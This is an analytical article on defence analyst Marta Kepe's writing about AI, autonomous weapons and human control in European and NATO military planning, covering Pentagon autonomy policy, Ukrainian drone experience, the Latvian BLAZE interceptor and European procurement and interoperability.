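# Marta Kepe on AI and Autonomy in European and NATO Military Planning

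## Who Marta Kepe is and what she has written about

Marta Kepe is a senior defence analyst at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that does much of its work for governments. She previously worked for the Latvian Ministry of Defence, and for most of her career she has studied how European countries, especially the Baltic states, prepare for a crisis or a war. Little of her work is about artificial intelligence. Her fullest discussion of it is *Considering Military Culture & Values When Adopting AI* (2020), an essay of about 1,500 words that deals mainly with the US armed forces and mentions allies only in passing.

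The wider subject is how European governments and NATO plan for forces that rely on AI and on machines that do part of their work without a person steering them. The war in Ukraine has made this a practical matter. *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) puts Ukraine's domestic drone production at seven million for 2026, up from almost nothing in 2022. European planners are watching the war as they decide what their forces should look like in the late 2030s. They are deciding now because a new ship or aircraft can take decades to design and bring into service.

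### Career

None of Kepe's public biographies dates her early posts. At the Latvian ministry she worked on regional military cooperation and assistance with defence reform, according to KCIS's *Marta Kepe*, a speaker's biography for a 2023 Canadian security conference. She also worked for the NATO Advisory Team in Kosovo. The Atlantic Council's *Marta Kepe*, an undated profile, also lists the National War College among her early posts. She has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University and speaks English, Latvian, French and Russian.

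The first firm date is June 2017, when Kepe signed *NATO* (2017), a RAND commentary on disinformation in the Baltic states, as a defence analyst at RAND Europe. She led projects there on the military capabilities Europe would need in future and on how several countries could buy, develop and maintain equipment together. By June 2020, when the AI essay came out, she had moved from RAND Europe to its parent organisation, RAND, and was a senior non-resident fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

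Her work at RAND supports the US Department of Defense. In 2023 she was also a fellow of the Irregular Warfare Initiative at the Modern War Institute, part of the US Army's academy at West Point. (Irregular warfare covers guerrillas, resistance movements and proxies.) By March 2025 she was an adjunct professor at Georgetown and sat on an Atlantic Council task group on national resilience, according to *Marta Kepe*, a biography from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Tallinn. She has also led the Nordic-Baltic courses at the Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, according to Georgetown University's *Marta Kepe*.

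Kepe wrote for a European agency while at RAND Europe, but her main client at RAND has been the Pentagon. That probably explains why her one essay on AI is about the American military, even though she is a Latvian specialist in European defence.

### Where AI sits in her work

Most of Kepe's research is about what a society can do to defend itself. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Marta Kepe* lists her interests as civilian resistance, national resilience, unconventional warfare, transatlantic defence, capability development, military industry and logistics, and the Russian military. Neither this biography nor any of her others mentions AI. She won a RAND award in 2022 for a report on how the Baltic states build resilience, which is the ability of a population and its institutions to keep going under attack or occupation.

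When Kepe wrote the 2017 commentary, NATO was sending around 3,000 troops to the Baltic states. She expected Russia to try to turn the public against them, both in the host countries and in the countries that sent them. She cited a recent story that German soldiers in Lithuania had raped a teenage girl. Lithuanian police investigated, found it false and traced the original email to a country outside the European Union. Kepe thought decades of Soviet propaganda had made the Baltic populations fairly resistant to such stories. In a Lithuanian poll from December 2016, 81 per cent of respondents supported a permanent NATO presence. She worried more about people in the sending countries, who knew less about Russian methods.

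She advised checking false stories quickly, getting the facts to the audiences those stories had reached, and no longer relying on rebuttal alone. She said NATO should put out its own account first, possibly with the host nations in the lead, and teach ordinary soldiers how such campaigns work. The piece discusses technology only as something that makes people easier to reach and deceive, and it does not mention AI.

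AI first appears in her published work through capability research. *A Constant Eye on the Future* (Hall, Black and colleagues, 2017), a three-page article in the magazine *European Defence Matters*, explains why European militaries must plan so far ahead. Kepe is the third of its four authors. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop their forces, commissioned a larger study, *Exploring Europe's capability requirements for 2035 and beyond* (Kepe, Black and colleagues, 2018), which came out in June 2018. Kepe is the first of its four authors.

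AI and autonomous systems are two of the study's twelve groups of technology, which also include sensors, satellites and nanotechnology. Nearly all its examples of AI are software that helps a commander see what is happening and decide what to do. For autonomous systems, it lists swarms of small craft, driverless supply vehicles, and machines that treat the wounded or carry them out under fire. Kepe and her co-authors treat legal and ethical questions as outside the study's scope, but they remark in one sentence that using autonomous systems in place of soldiers may change how people understand the military profession and its ideas of honour and courage, which anticipates the later essay.

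It is hard to say how much of the 2018 study is Kepe's own opinion, and it would be a mistake to quote all of it as hers. She had three co-authors, and the list of capability requirements came solely from a tabletop exercise in Brussels in June 2017 with planners and researchers from the member states and officials from the EU and NATO. The public document is also a short, unclassified summary. It is backed by three longer RAND reports from 2017 and 2018, each with Kepe as first author.

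The 2020 essay is different because she wrote it alone. *Small Wars Journal*, an online magazine on irregular conflict, published it on 15 June 2020, and RAND reposted it a week later, with small changes of style, as *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020). She writes that AI could unsettle the values of the military profession and lower the standing of human decision-makers. According to a note under the original, she had studied how new technologies affect military requirements and the skills that defence workers need, which is the clearest link between the essay and the rest of her research.

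No later article, report, interview or talk by Kepe on AI, drones or autonomy is known from 2021 to 2026, though there may well be some. In 2023 KCIS listed a study of the "technological strengths and capabilities" of allies and adversaries among her recent projects, and work for a defence department is not always published. But in 2026 RAND published an overview of its own drone research, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues), and Kepe is not one of its six authors.

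Her known public writing on AI consists of one short essay and parts of a co-written study. Both predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the essay by twenty months. Evidence of what armies have since learned about drones and targeting software has to come from other people's work, which can support or weaken her arguments but is not part of them.

### Terms of art

Writers on military AI often use the same words for different things. The meanings below are the ones that matter for Kepe's arguments and her critics'.

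| Term | Meaning | Everyday military example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous system | A machine that carries out some or all of a task, such as navigating or tracking a target, without a person steering each step | A drone that keeps following a moving truck after jamming cuts its radio link |
| Remotely piloted system | An uncrewed vehicle or aircraft that a person controls from a distance | A small drone that a soldier steers through video goggles |
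| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which the system cannot use force until a person approves that use | An air-defence battery that displays a target and waits for an officer to order the launch |
| Human on the loop | An arrangement in which the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it | A ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to switch it off |
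| Decision-support system | Software that sorts data and suggests options or targets, leaving the decision to a person | A program that marks likely artillery positions in a day's drone footage for an analyst to check |
| OODA loop | The cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, used to describe decisions in combat | A tank crew sees a flash on a ridge, recognises an anti-tank team, chooses to reverse and pulls back behind a wall |
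| Command and control | The people, procedures and software through which commanders direct forces | A brigade headquarters orders a battalion across a river and follows its progress on a shared map |
| Doctrine | The agreed principles by which armed forces fight | The principle that tanks do not enter a town without infantry beside them |
| Capability planning | Deciding years ahead what forces must be able to do and what equipment, people and training that requires | A navy decides now that in 2035 it must clear mines without sailors aboard, then orders the boats and trains the operators |
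| Interoperability | The ability of different countries' forces and equipment to exchange data and operate together | A Danish observer sends coordinates straight into the fire-control computer of a German gun |

If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

Both labels describe the role people play in operating a machine, and a crew can often change that role with a switch. The labels don't depend on how capable the machine is, so a fairly simple gun may have a human only on the loop even when a very capable drone has one in the loop. Kepe's example in the essay is the Phalanx, an American gun system that detects, evaluates, tracks and engages close-in threats under computer control. A crew that sets it to automatic is on the loop, and this didn't require any recent advance in AI.

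A single drone can also move between the first two rows of the table during one flight, if a soldier steers it most of the way and software takes over for the last few hundred metres. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places Ukrainian practice at roughly this stage. It found real progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air, but full autonomy remained an aspiration and human oversight remained critical in decisions to engage. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russia and Ukraine as racing to automate targeting and battlefield analysis, but judged that the revolution had not yet arrived. A year later, Matlack and Gill cited an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience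 and adaptability.

Kepe does not always keep to these distinctions. She separates remotely piloted, automated and partly autonomous systems in the essay, but later lists the Predator among "autonomous vehicles and aircraft". A crew on the ground flew the Predator, so it is remotely piloted by the table's definition. Her remarks on autonomy therefore sometimes cover machines that a person was steering.

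### Who decides what in Europe

National governments own the armed forces, set the budgets and sign the contracts. NATO works out what the alliance must be able to do, gives each ally capability targets through its defence planning process, and agrees technical standards that let different countries' equipment work together. It cannot make a government buy anything. The EU helps fund defence research and joint purchases. It also has an advisory planning document, the Capability Development Plan, which the European Defence Agency has drawn up with member states since 2008. Kepe's 2018 study contributed to the plan's longest-term part. The agency has since published a successor to the study, *Enhancing EU Military Capabilities Beyond 2040*, which covers developments twenty years or more ahead and also offers governments factors to consider.

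In 2018 the European Defence Agency and NATO had 22 members in common. Since then Britain has left the EU, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, so 23 of the EU's 27 states now belong to both. A defence ministry in one of those 23 states answers to its own parliament for its budget, but takes targets from NATO and priorities from the EU.

Responsibility for defence spending is divided in the same way. *NATO's New Defence Spending Target* (ICDS, 2026) sets out what the allies agreed at their 2025 summit in The Hague, which is that by 2035 each country should spend 3.5 per cent of its GDP on hard defence and another 1.5 per cent on defence-related projects. Each government still decides what to buy. If Latvia wants drones to watch its coast, NATO can tell it what the alliance needs to see there, and the EU may pay part of the cost if Estonia and Lithuania join the order, but the Latvian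 government decides whether to buy drones and which ones.

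## AI, the military profession and human control

### The argument of the 2020 essay

Kepe writes that the ancient Greeks treated combat as a test of character and expected the best warriors to be aristocrats, who could afford the training and equipment. New weapons repeatedly undermined such ideas. When English peasants with longbows killed French nobles on horseback, the French church turned against "missile weapons". In the fifteenth century, critics called the first users of gunpowder cowards for shooting men they did not dare to face, and later critics said much the same about the machine gun and uncrewed weapons. Kepe concludes that a disruptive technology forces armies to change their culture as well as their doctrine, which can take a long time.

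Kepe thinks AI will speed up soldiers' move away from direct combat, which has been under way for more than two centuries. Commanders no longer lead from the front, and with AI, people could go from fighting to supervising machines that fight.

Most of the essay is about what would follow. Armed forces might come to value skill in building and maintaining AI-enabled weapons above skill in combat. They would need more programmers and engineers, and Kepe asks how the promotion system would reward valuable people who never deploy. She wonders whether a "new caste" would emerge to operate remote weapons, with its own physical standards, career paths and awards. Officers risk finding that machines make better decisions than they do. Eventually the public might stop seeing soldiers as people who risk their lives, and then reconsider what it owes veterans and whether it needs a large standing force.

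Kepe says these changes may take decades. She fears they could divide the armed forces internally and from the rest of society, leaving the US and its allies open to exploitation and less effective in war. The link from division to military weakness is the weakest step in the essay, because she gives no case in which a dispute over military status lost a battle or gave an enemy an opening. The history she recounts suggests a milder outcome, since gunpowder and machine guns became ordinary equipment and soldiers are no longer called cowards for using firearms.

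She still thinks there are good reasons to adopt AI. People cannot decide fast enough to manage a dispersed battlefield, and political leaders will not find it easier to send troops into danger as weapons gain range and power. Rivals are investing heavily in AI. Americans value their military to the extent that it succeeds, so if AI helps it win, soldiers and civilians will have to adapt.

Kepe wants leaders to teach the public how soldiers use AI and, if necessary, reassure people that the human soldier still matters and that fighting with AI is not cowardly. She also wants a debate that includes technologists, researchers, defence planners, serving officers and enlisted personnel. These proposals are sensible but thin, because she raises hard questions about promotion, benefits and awards without proposing an answer to any of them.

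### The medal dispute

The essay's only detailed example of such a quarrel is the Distinguished Warfare Medal, which Kepe dates to 2016, but the dispute took place in 2013. *Hagel eliminates 'Distinguished Warfare Medal'* (Garamone, 2013) reports that the Pentagon announced the medal on 13 February 2013 for people who affected combat from a distance, such as drone crews and cyber operators. It would have ranked just above the Bronze Star, and also above the Purple Heart, which goes to troops wounded or killed in action. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected, and a new defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it on 15 April.

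Hagel instead promised a small device to pin to existing medals. The Pentagon did not announce the device, an "R" for "remote", until January 2016 (Ferdinando, 2016, *Pentagon announces changes to military decorations, awards program*). Kepe seems to have treated the two announcements as one. The Pentagon backed down quickly but took almost three years to introduce the replacement.

The wrong date does little harm to Kepe's argument, and Hagel's memo helps it. He wanted to keep combat medals for people who "incur the physical risk and hardship of combat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kepe expects AI to strain this idea of honour. But many objectors disliked the medal's rank more than the idea of recognising drone crews. The VFW, a large American veterans' organisation, welcomed the cancellation and in the same statement praised the "tremendous real-time impact" of drone operators.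 Seck (2016), in *Pentagon Debuts 'R' Award Device for Drone Warfare to Mixed Reviews*, found a much quieter reception for the "R". One retired Marine pilot called it a good step, while a former Army drone operator still wanted a proper medal.

The dispute was also more about distance than AI, because the drone crews were flying their aircraft themselves. The U.S. Air Force awards the "R" device for "direct hands-on employment of a weapon system". Someone who approves targets that software has picked may not qualify, so the armed forces could easily have the same dispute again.

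Something like Kepe's new caste may now be forming. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's drone efforts together. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo sets a goal of having the command operating by October 2027.

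CSIS found that soldiers in Ukraine can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day. If that holds elsewhere, the operators may be ordinary soldiers with a little extra training, and the scarce specialists will be the engineers who write the software, many of them civilians in private companies.

### Does reliance on machines weaken moral judgement?

Kepe writes that "some research suggests" people who use AI may become worse at decisions that involve morality, self-control or empathy. She does not name the research, and direct evidence for so broad a claim is hard to find.

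*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, offers the nearest support for the claim that working with AI wears down a person's moral ability in general, but it draws on work about related problems. People who depend on automation can lose the skill to do a task themselves. Psychological distance reduces concern for others and can weaken restraint. Operators may also take the blame for outcomes they barely controlled, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". None of this work shows a general moral decline, and the point about distance applies equally to artillery crews.

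In July 2020, a reader named Tom Triumph commented under Kepe's essay that few soldiers would overrule an AI assessment. A soldier who disagrees with the machine needs more than a hunch and takes the blame if the hunch is wrong, while one who goes along can blame the system. This would weaken oversight even if nobody's conscience changed.

### What the Pentagon's rules say

Kepe thought people were unlikely to leave the OODA loop soon, because AI decision-making is a "black box". She also expected the armed forces to follow civilian companies in gradually shifting authority from people to algorithms.

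To support her first prediction, she wrote that the Pentagon had announced AI would not make any "kill" decisions. An official may well have said so, but it was not the policy. The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. FAS, an American research group, noted at the time that the directive covered weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

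The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from August 2018, almost two years before Kepe's essay, called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. A commander can exercise this judgement when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

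According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive relies mainly on testing and sign-off. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot stay within its commander's intentions, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

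According to Breaking Defense, a January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

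Some members of Congress are uneasy about the rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version compressed testing or left less room for human judgement. Another Democratic senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the existing directive into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The Pentagon still describes its policy much as Kepe did. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's categories don't support that, since one covers weapons that need no further human input once activated. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that some American weapons could already act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous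 only because policy restricts their use. For those weapons, officials could therefore take the human out of the loop without buying new equipment.

Kepe's second prediction has held up better. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, using AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, Bloomberg reported in June that under a new, unpublished targeting doctrine, commanders monitor strikes that AI initiates and can veto them. This account is second-hand, so it needs some caution. If it is right, American doctrine now allows for a human on the loop in some strikes.

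### BLAZE, from radar cue to detonation

The Latvian interceptor drone BLAZE does nearly everything by itself but leaves the decision to a person. Origin Robotics builds it in Riga to destroy attack drones like the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now manufactures. Raitis Kipurs, the company's head of marketing, describes an interception in the Wilson Center's *The Drone Revolution*.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it |
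|---|---|---|
| Cue | BLAZE receives radar data on the target's position relative to its own | Machine |
| Approach | The autopilot flies BLAZE to a position behind the target | Machine |
| Lock | BLAZE switches to its cameras, locks onto the target and follows it | Machine |
| Decision | The operator chooses whether to intercept | Person |
| If yes | BLAZE closes in and detonates its warhead | Machine |
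| If no | The operator calls BLAZE back, and it disarms its warhead and lands on its tail for reuse | Person, then machine |

Kipurs calls BLAZE "fully autonomous" and also says the operator is "always in the loop". He can say both because the machine does all the flying and the operator decides only whether to use force. Under the American directive, BLAZE would probably count as semi-autonomous. Operating it is close to the supervising job that Kepe expected, because it requires judgement but no flying skill.

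That judgement can be difficult. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones bound for Russia crashed into a fuel depot in eastern Latvia after a false signal, presumably Russian, threw them off course. The row that followed brought down the Latvian government. Baiba Braže, the foreign minister, told the Wilson Center that shooting down a drone over a city can be more dangerous than letting it fall in a field. A BLAZE operator may therefore have to work out whose drone it is and what lies beneath it. Kipurs does not say how many seconds the operator has to decide, how many interceptors one person can handle in a large raid, or what BLAZE does if jamming cuts the link before the operator decides.

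The Latvian, Estonian and Belgian armed forces have deployed BLAZE, according to Kipurs. Jon Gruen, who runs a rival American manufacturer, says "true autonomy doesn't exist today" in the fast interceptors that Ukraine makes, because pilots steer them by video. He also says his own company's interceptors hunt fully autonomously. Both men have a commercial interest, and neither uses "autonomous" quite as the directive does.

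### Approval, speed and judgement

Raluca Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, argues that a person can stay in the loop and still decide very little. Her main example is Lavender, software that Israel used to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men as possible targets. Analysts reportedly spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. She says human oversight in such cases is often "procedurally present but substantively empty". She wants European doctrine to protect enough time for someone to question the software's recommendation and overrule it, even if some targeting stays slow.

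Kepe worries that people will visibly lose their role and their standing with it, while Csernatoni worries that they will keep the role only on paper, so that nobody notices the loss. Csernatoni's concern is a problem for Kepe's remedy, because if an analyst has twenty seconds to decide, an official who reassures the public that a human still decides is misleading it.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems like Lavender because they are not weapons. A similar American programme could influence thousands of strikes without the directive's review. Csernatoni's evidence is strongest on software that proposes targets long before anyone fires, and it applies less to a weapon like BLAZE, whose target is a machine.

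Other writers think jamming and speed leave armies little choice but to use more autonomy. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report with funding from several defence and AI companies, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connections. A drone cut off from its operator cannot request approval. CSIS found that autonomous navigation in Ukraine raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and cut the number needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two.

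Those figures are impressive, but most of the gain comes from software that guides the drone after a person has picked the target, which is also how BLAZE works. The figures do not show that a drone needs to pick its own targets, although some people draw that conclusion. Daniels does not argue for taking people out of the decision to engage. He says the technology has advanced faster than the training, the testing and the rules about who has authority over it.

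*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* is more hopeful about soldiers than either Kepe or Csernatoni. It accepts that a commander who approves a strike without scrutiny does not really control it, but treats this as a problem training can fix. Leaders would practise with the AI switched off and with plausible but wrong recommendations. Courage could come to include challenging the AI under pressure. The article points out that armies absorbed drone crews and cyber specialists even though neither fitted the old image of the soldier.

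The article's best evidence is an existing practice in the Australian artillery. Gunners let a computer calculate their firing data, but someone must check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. This keeps most of the speed while still giving a person a real check. It probably works because a person can calculate the right answer. Checking whether a man on a list is a fighter is much harder, and for that the article has proposals but no results.

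### Transatlantic differences and the Geneva talks

Allied governments describe human control in similar but not identical words. The US asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. None of these phrases specifies how much judgment, oversight or care is appropriate.

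The gap between American and European practice is wider. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, writes that the US, Israel and Ukraine use AI across military operations, including targeting, while America's European allies have generally been more restrained. He says Washington has moved away from a 2024 set of principles for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Kliman also notes that the EU has no explicit rules of its own on military AI, so European governments could abandon their restraint. He suggests the two sides first agree standards for less contentious uses such as logistics and cyber defence.

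Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Decisions in this forum need consensus, so either country could block a strong text. Governments have also never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, so the experts will need to write one. If they define it as a machine that selects and attacks targets, software like Lavender could fall outside the rules.

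### What evidence would separate these views

Armies could test Csernatoni's claim with records they may already have, by measuring how long operators spend on each recommendation, how often they reject one, and how often those rejections are correct. An army could also plant false targets in an exercise and count how many the operators catch as the pace rises. If they catch few at combat speed, their approval does little to prevent errors. The Australian argument looks right if operators catch many more after practising with the AI switched off.

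The case for more autonomy depends on the risk that jamming will cut a drone's link to its operator. The fair comparison is therefore between drones that lose the link after a person has picked the target and drones that pick targets themselves. If the drones with human-picked targets hit nearly as often and make fewer mistakes, armies have little reason to stop having people make that decision. BLAZE's users could help by publishing how often jamming cuts the link before the operator has decided.

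Kepe's predictions will take the longest to check. Promotion and retention figures from the new American command will be a first test of whether the military rewards people who supervise machines as well as it rewards people who fight. Testing her larger claim, about respect for soldiers and what a country owes its veterans, would require decades of surveys that repeat the same questions and can separate the effect of AI from that of unpopular wars.

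## Procurement speed and interoperability in Europe and NATO

### Kepe's research on European equipment

Two of Kepe's studies for the European Defence Agency, both written jointly, deal with what European armed forces should buy and how.

Kepe wrote the 2018 study of capability requirements with James Black, Jack Melling and Jess Plumridge. The RAND team, with help from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, looked for technologies and social trends that could change what armed forces need, and wrote scenarios for future conflicts. They also examined whether European industry could meet the requirements from the Brussels exercise and where it depended on other countries.

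Two of the seven requirements are sharing information across multinational forces and making decisions faster. Kepe and colleagues suggested using AI to quickly sort data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. They warned that advanced equipment might be obsolete by the time anyone used it. They expected European forces to move towards modular designs, a mix of expensive and cheap systems, and open architectures, meaning published interfaces that let one company's parts work with another's.

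Much of that is still accurate. But they mentioned fleets of cheap, disposable drones as something non-state groups might improvise, and nothing in the published summary suggests that a national army would soon use millions of them.

The second study, *Opportunities for European collaboration in armoured vehicles*, does not cover AI, but it shows why European countries find it hard to buy equipment together. Kepe, Muravska and colleagues (2019) counted about 37,000 vehicles in the countries they covered, from as many as 47 families of tracked vehicles and more than 35 of wheeled ones. Europe had 18 manufacturers, twice as many as the United States.

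RAND's *Opportunities for collaborative armoured vehicle investment*, a summary of the study, lists five ways to cooperate:

- share a pool of spare parts
- overhaul vehicles at one multinational facility
- develop and buy a common upgrade
- order an existing vehicle together
- design a new vehicle together

Countries could save money and operate together more easily. But they would have to agree on what they need, which the study treats as one of the hardest parts, and accept some dependence on each other.

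The savings from joint buying are less certain than its supporters suggest. EUISS, the EU's security think tank, found little systematic evidence that joint programmes generally save money, or that they are late and over budget by default. Governments also do less joint buying than they have promised. Tothova and Clapp (2026), in *EU joint defence procurement*, describe collaboration as limited despite record defence spending in 2025 and an EU benchmark of 35 per cent.

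In May 2026, defence ministers approved a joint procurement centre inside the European Defence Agency. It will buy urgently needed equipment but not tanks, fighter jets or frigates, according to the agency's *Buying military equipment together*. The centre seems suited to buying small drones.

Kepe also co-wrote *Vision on Defence-Related Skills for Europe Today and Tomorrow* (Galai, Retter and colleagues, 2019), a report with more than ten authors. Of her joint work, it is probably the closest to the concerns about programmers and engineers in the essay.

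*Understanding Partner Preferences in the Selection of Defense Capabilities* (Winn, McCulloch and colleagues, 2026), RAND's recent report on how countries choose suppliers, does not list Kepe among its nine authors. RAND's *Stephanie Pezard — Publications* lists a 2025 RAND report on third-party suppliers, but it is not clear whether Kepe worked on it.

### From requirement to software update

If the Latvian defence ministry decides to buy those drones to watch its coast, it first has to say what they must do, such as spot a small boat at night, and then turn that into specifications a supplier can meet. The requirements for a ship would probably still make sense in ten years, but a drone also has to cope with whatever jamming the enemy is using at the time. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side finds a countermeasure, according to *Responsible Procurement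 of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

A ministry with a yearly budget has to request funds before the supplier has written the software that the drones will eventually use. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the EU's Defence Readiness Omnibus is meant to ease up to €800 billion of investment by simplifying the rules on procurement and on moving defence goods between member states. The Omnibus may cut paperwork, but each parliament will still follow its own budget calendar.

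Testing is harder for AI than for most military hardware. A missile behaves in much the same way each time it receives the same inputs, so engineers can measure its behaviour and repeat the test. For machine learning, they rely mainly on simulations and field trials, which provide only partial evidence of how a system will behave. The supplier may also retrain the model after testing, and the earlier results are then less informative about the new version. In November 2025 Britain began piloting an "AI Model Arena" that compares models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks. If Latvia armed its drones, it would also need a legal review, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully.

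An ordinary contract describes a finished product. For software, the ministry may do better to pay for continuing updates, but it then depends on the supplier after delivery. Ukraine has shortened procurement by letting military units choose their own products. In April 2025 its state technology programme, Brave1, opened an online market where units can buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products.

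The last two steps, fielding and updating, now overlap. Since 2024, British policy has been to deliver a basic usable version quickly and improve it in service. Software engineers have called this approach spiral development since the 1980s.

| Purchase or product | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | Mid-1990s to 2011, from first concept to first deliveries | What happened |
| New ship, aircraft or vehicle under the traditional approach | Every 15–20 years or more | Estimate from 2018 |
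| British equipment programme | Up to five years | Limit set in 2024 |
| British digital programme | Up to three years | Limit set in 2024 |
| Replicator, an American plan for thousands of cheap autonomous systems | 18–24 months from August 2023 | Target |
| Commercial AI product | Weeks or months | Companies' evidence to British MPs |

The 15–20-year figure comes from Kepe and colleagues, and the other figures come from Goussac and Boulanin. They are not strictly comparable, because the British limits and the Replicator target are government goals. Palantir and Anduril, the companies that gave evidence to MPs, gain if governments buy faster. But even the three-year British limit gives an enemy enough time to make a drone's software useless several times.

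Long-range planning is still necessary for deciding how many operators to train, which radio frequencies to reserve and what a ship must be able to carry. It becomes a problem when it also fixes the software years ahead. With the open architectures in the 2018 study, a ministry could keep an aircraft for twenty years and replace its software every few months. This works only if testers can keep up with the updates and the contract gives the ministry the right to change suppliers.

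A country that buys fast on its own may also end up with equipment that its allies cannot connect to. Winn and colleagues describe how Poland roughly balanced speed and compatibility when it bought light attack aircraft from South Korea. Poland wanted to support Ukraine without weakening its own forces, and it kept the loss of interoperability as small as the short timetable allowed.

### Swarms first or data first?

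In *NATO Drones*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, Alex Fink and James Westlake (2026) think NATO is moving too slowly. Swarm software lets drones share information and divide up tasks, so one operator can supervise several of them. The operator still confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Without the software, each drone needs separate handling, and an army runs short of skilled pilots long before drones. Fink and Westlake write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, many of them under jamming.

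The number is impressive, but it doesn't show how many drones flew together on each mission, how often they hit their targets, or how they compared with drones flown one at a time. Fink and Westlake also disclose that they develop these systems. Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the number, is that allies already have advanced drones but have not consistently written coordinated autonomy into doctrine, procurement or training, and that they can hardly learn to use swarms without having any.

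Noah Sylvia draws almost the opposite lesson from the same war in *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that connecting systems and data has mattered more to Ukraine's success than AI has. Most Ukrainian AI does narrow jobs, such as following an object in a video feed or navigating without satellite signals. The Sky Sentinel gun turret can in theory shoot down drones by itself, but crews rarely if ever let it, and they still fire it by remote control. Technicians told Sylvia that they lacked good enough data to train the software.

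AI needs a steady supply of good data, but Ukraine's forces are fairly decentralised, so reliable feeds are hard to get even for routine work. An army that buys AI before it has reliable data may therefore have nothing useful to put into it. Sylvia relies on his own observations and conversations in Ukraine, which are valuable for explaining how people use the systems but cannot be used to measure how much each system contributed to winning a battle.

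His ranking also looks weaker for strike drones than for headquarters software. The narrow guidance software that produced the hit rates CSIS found is most useful when jamming has cut the drone off from every network, and better integration cannot help it then.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Fink and Westlake write that autonomy "does not compensate for unreliable information", and their first request to NATO is a common standard for how accurate, recent and well checked intelligence must be before an autonomous system acts on it. The two sides disagree about what to buy next. There is a good case for buying more onboard software now for strike drones near the front. For anything that depends on several countries' sensors, such as air defence, RUSI's sequence makes more sense.

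Kepe's joint work is closer to RUSI's position. The 2018 study treats information sharing as necessary for every military task, and most of its AI examples would be useless without shared data. It also lists swarms as a possible European capability, which supports the direction CEPA's authors want but not their urgency.

### Rules for suppliers and reliance on American AI

Goussac and Boulanin accept that armed forces want AI quickly, but argue that governments should use procurement to enforce their promises about responsible use. Many decisions that determine whether people can understand and control a system are made during design and procurement, and are expensive to change later. Buying quickly also saves no time if a ministry finds out after delivery that it cannot use the weapon lawfully.

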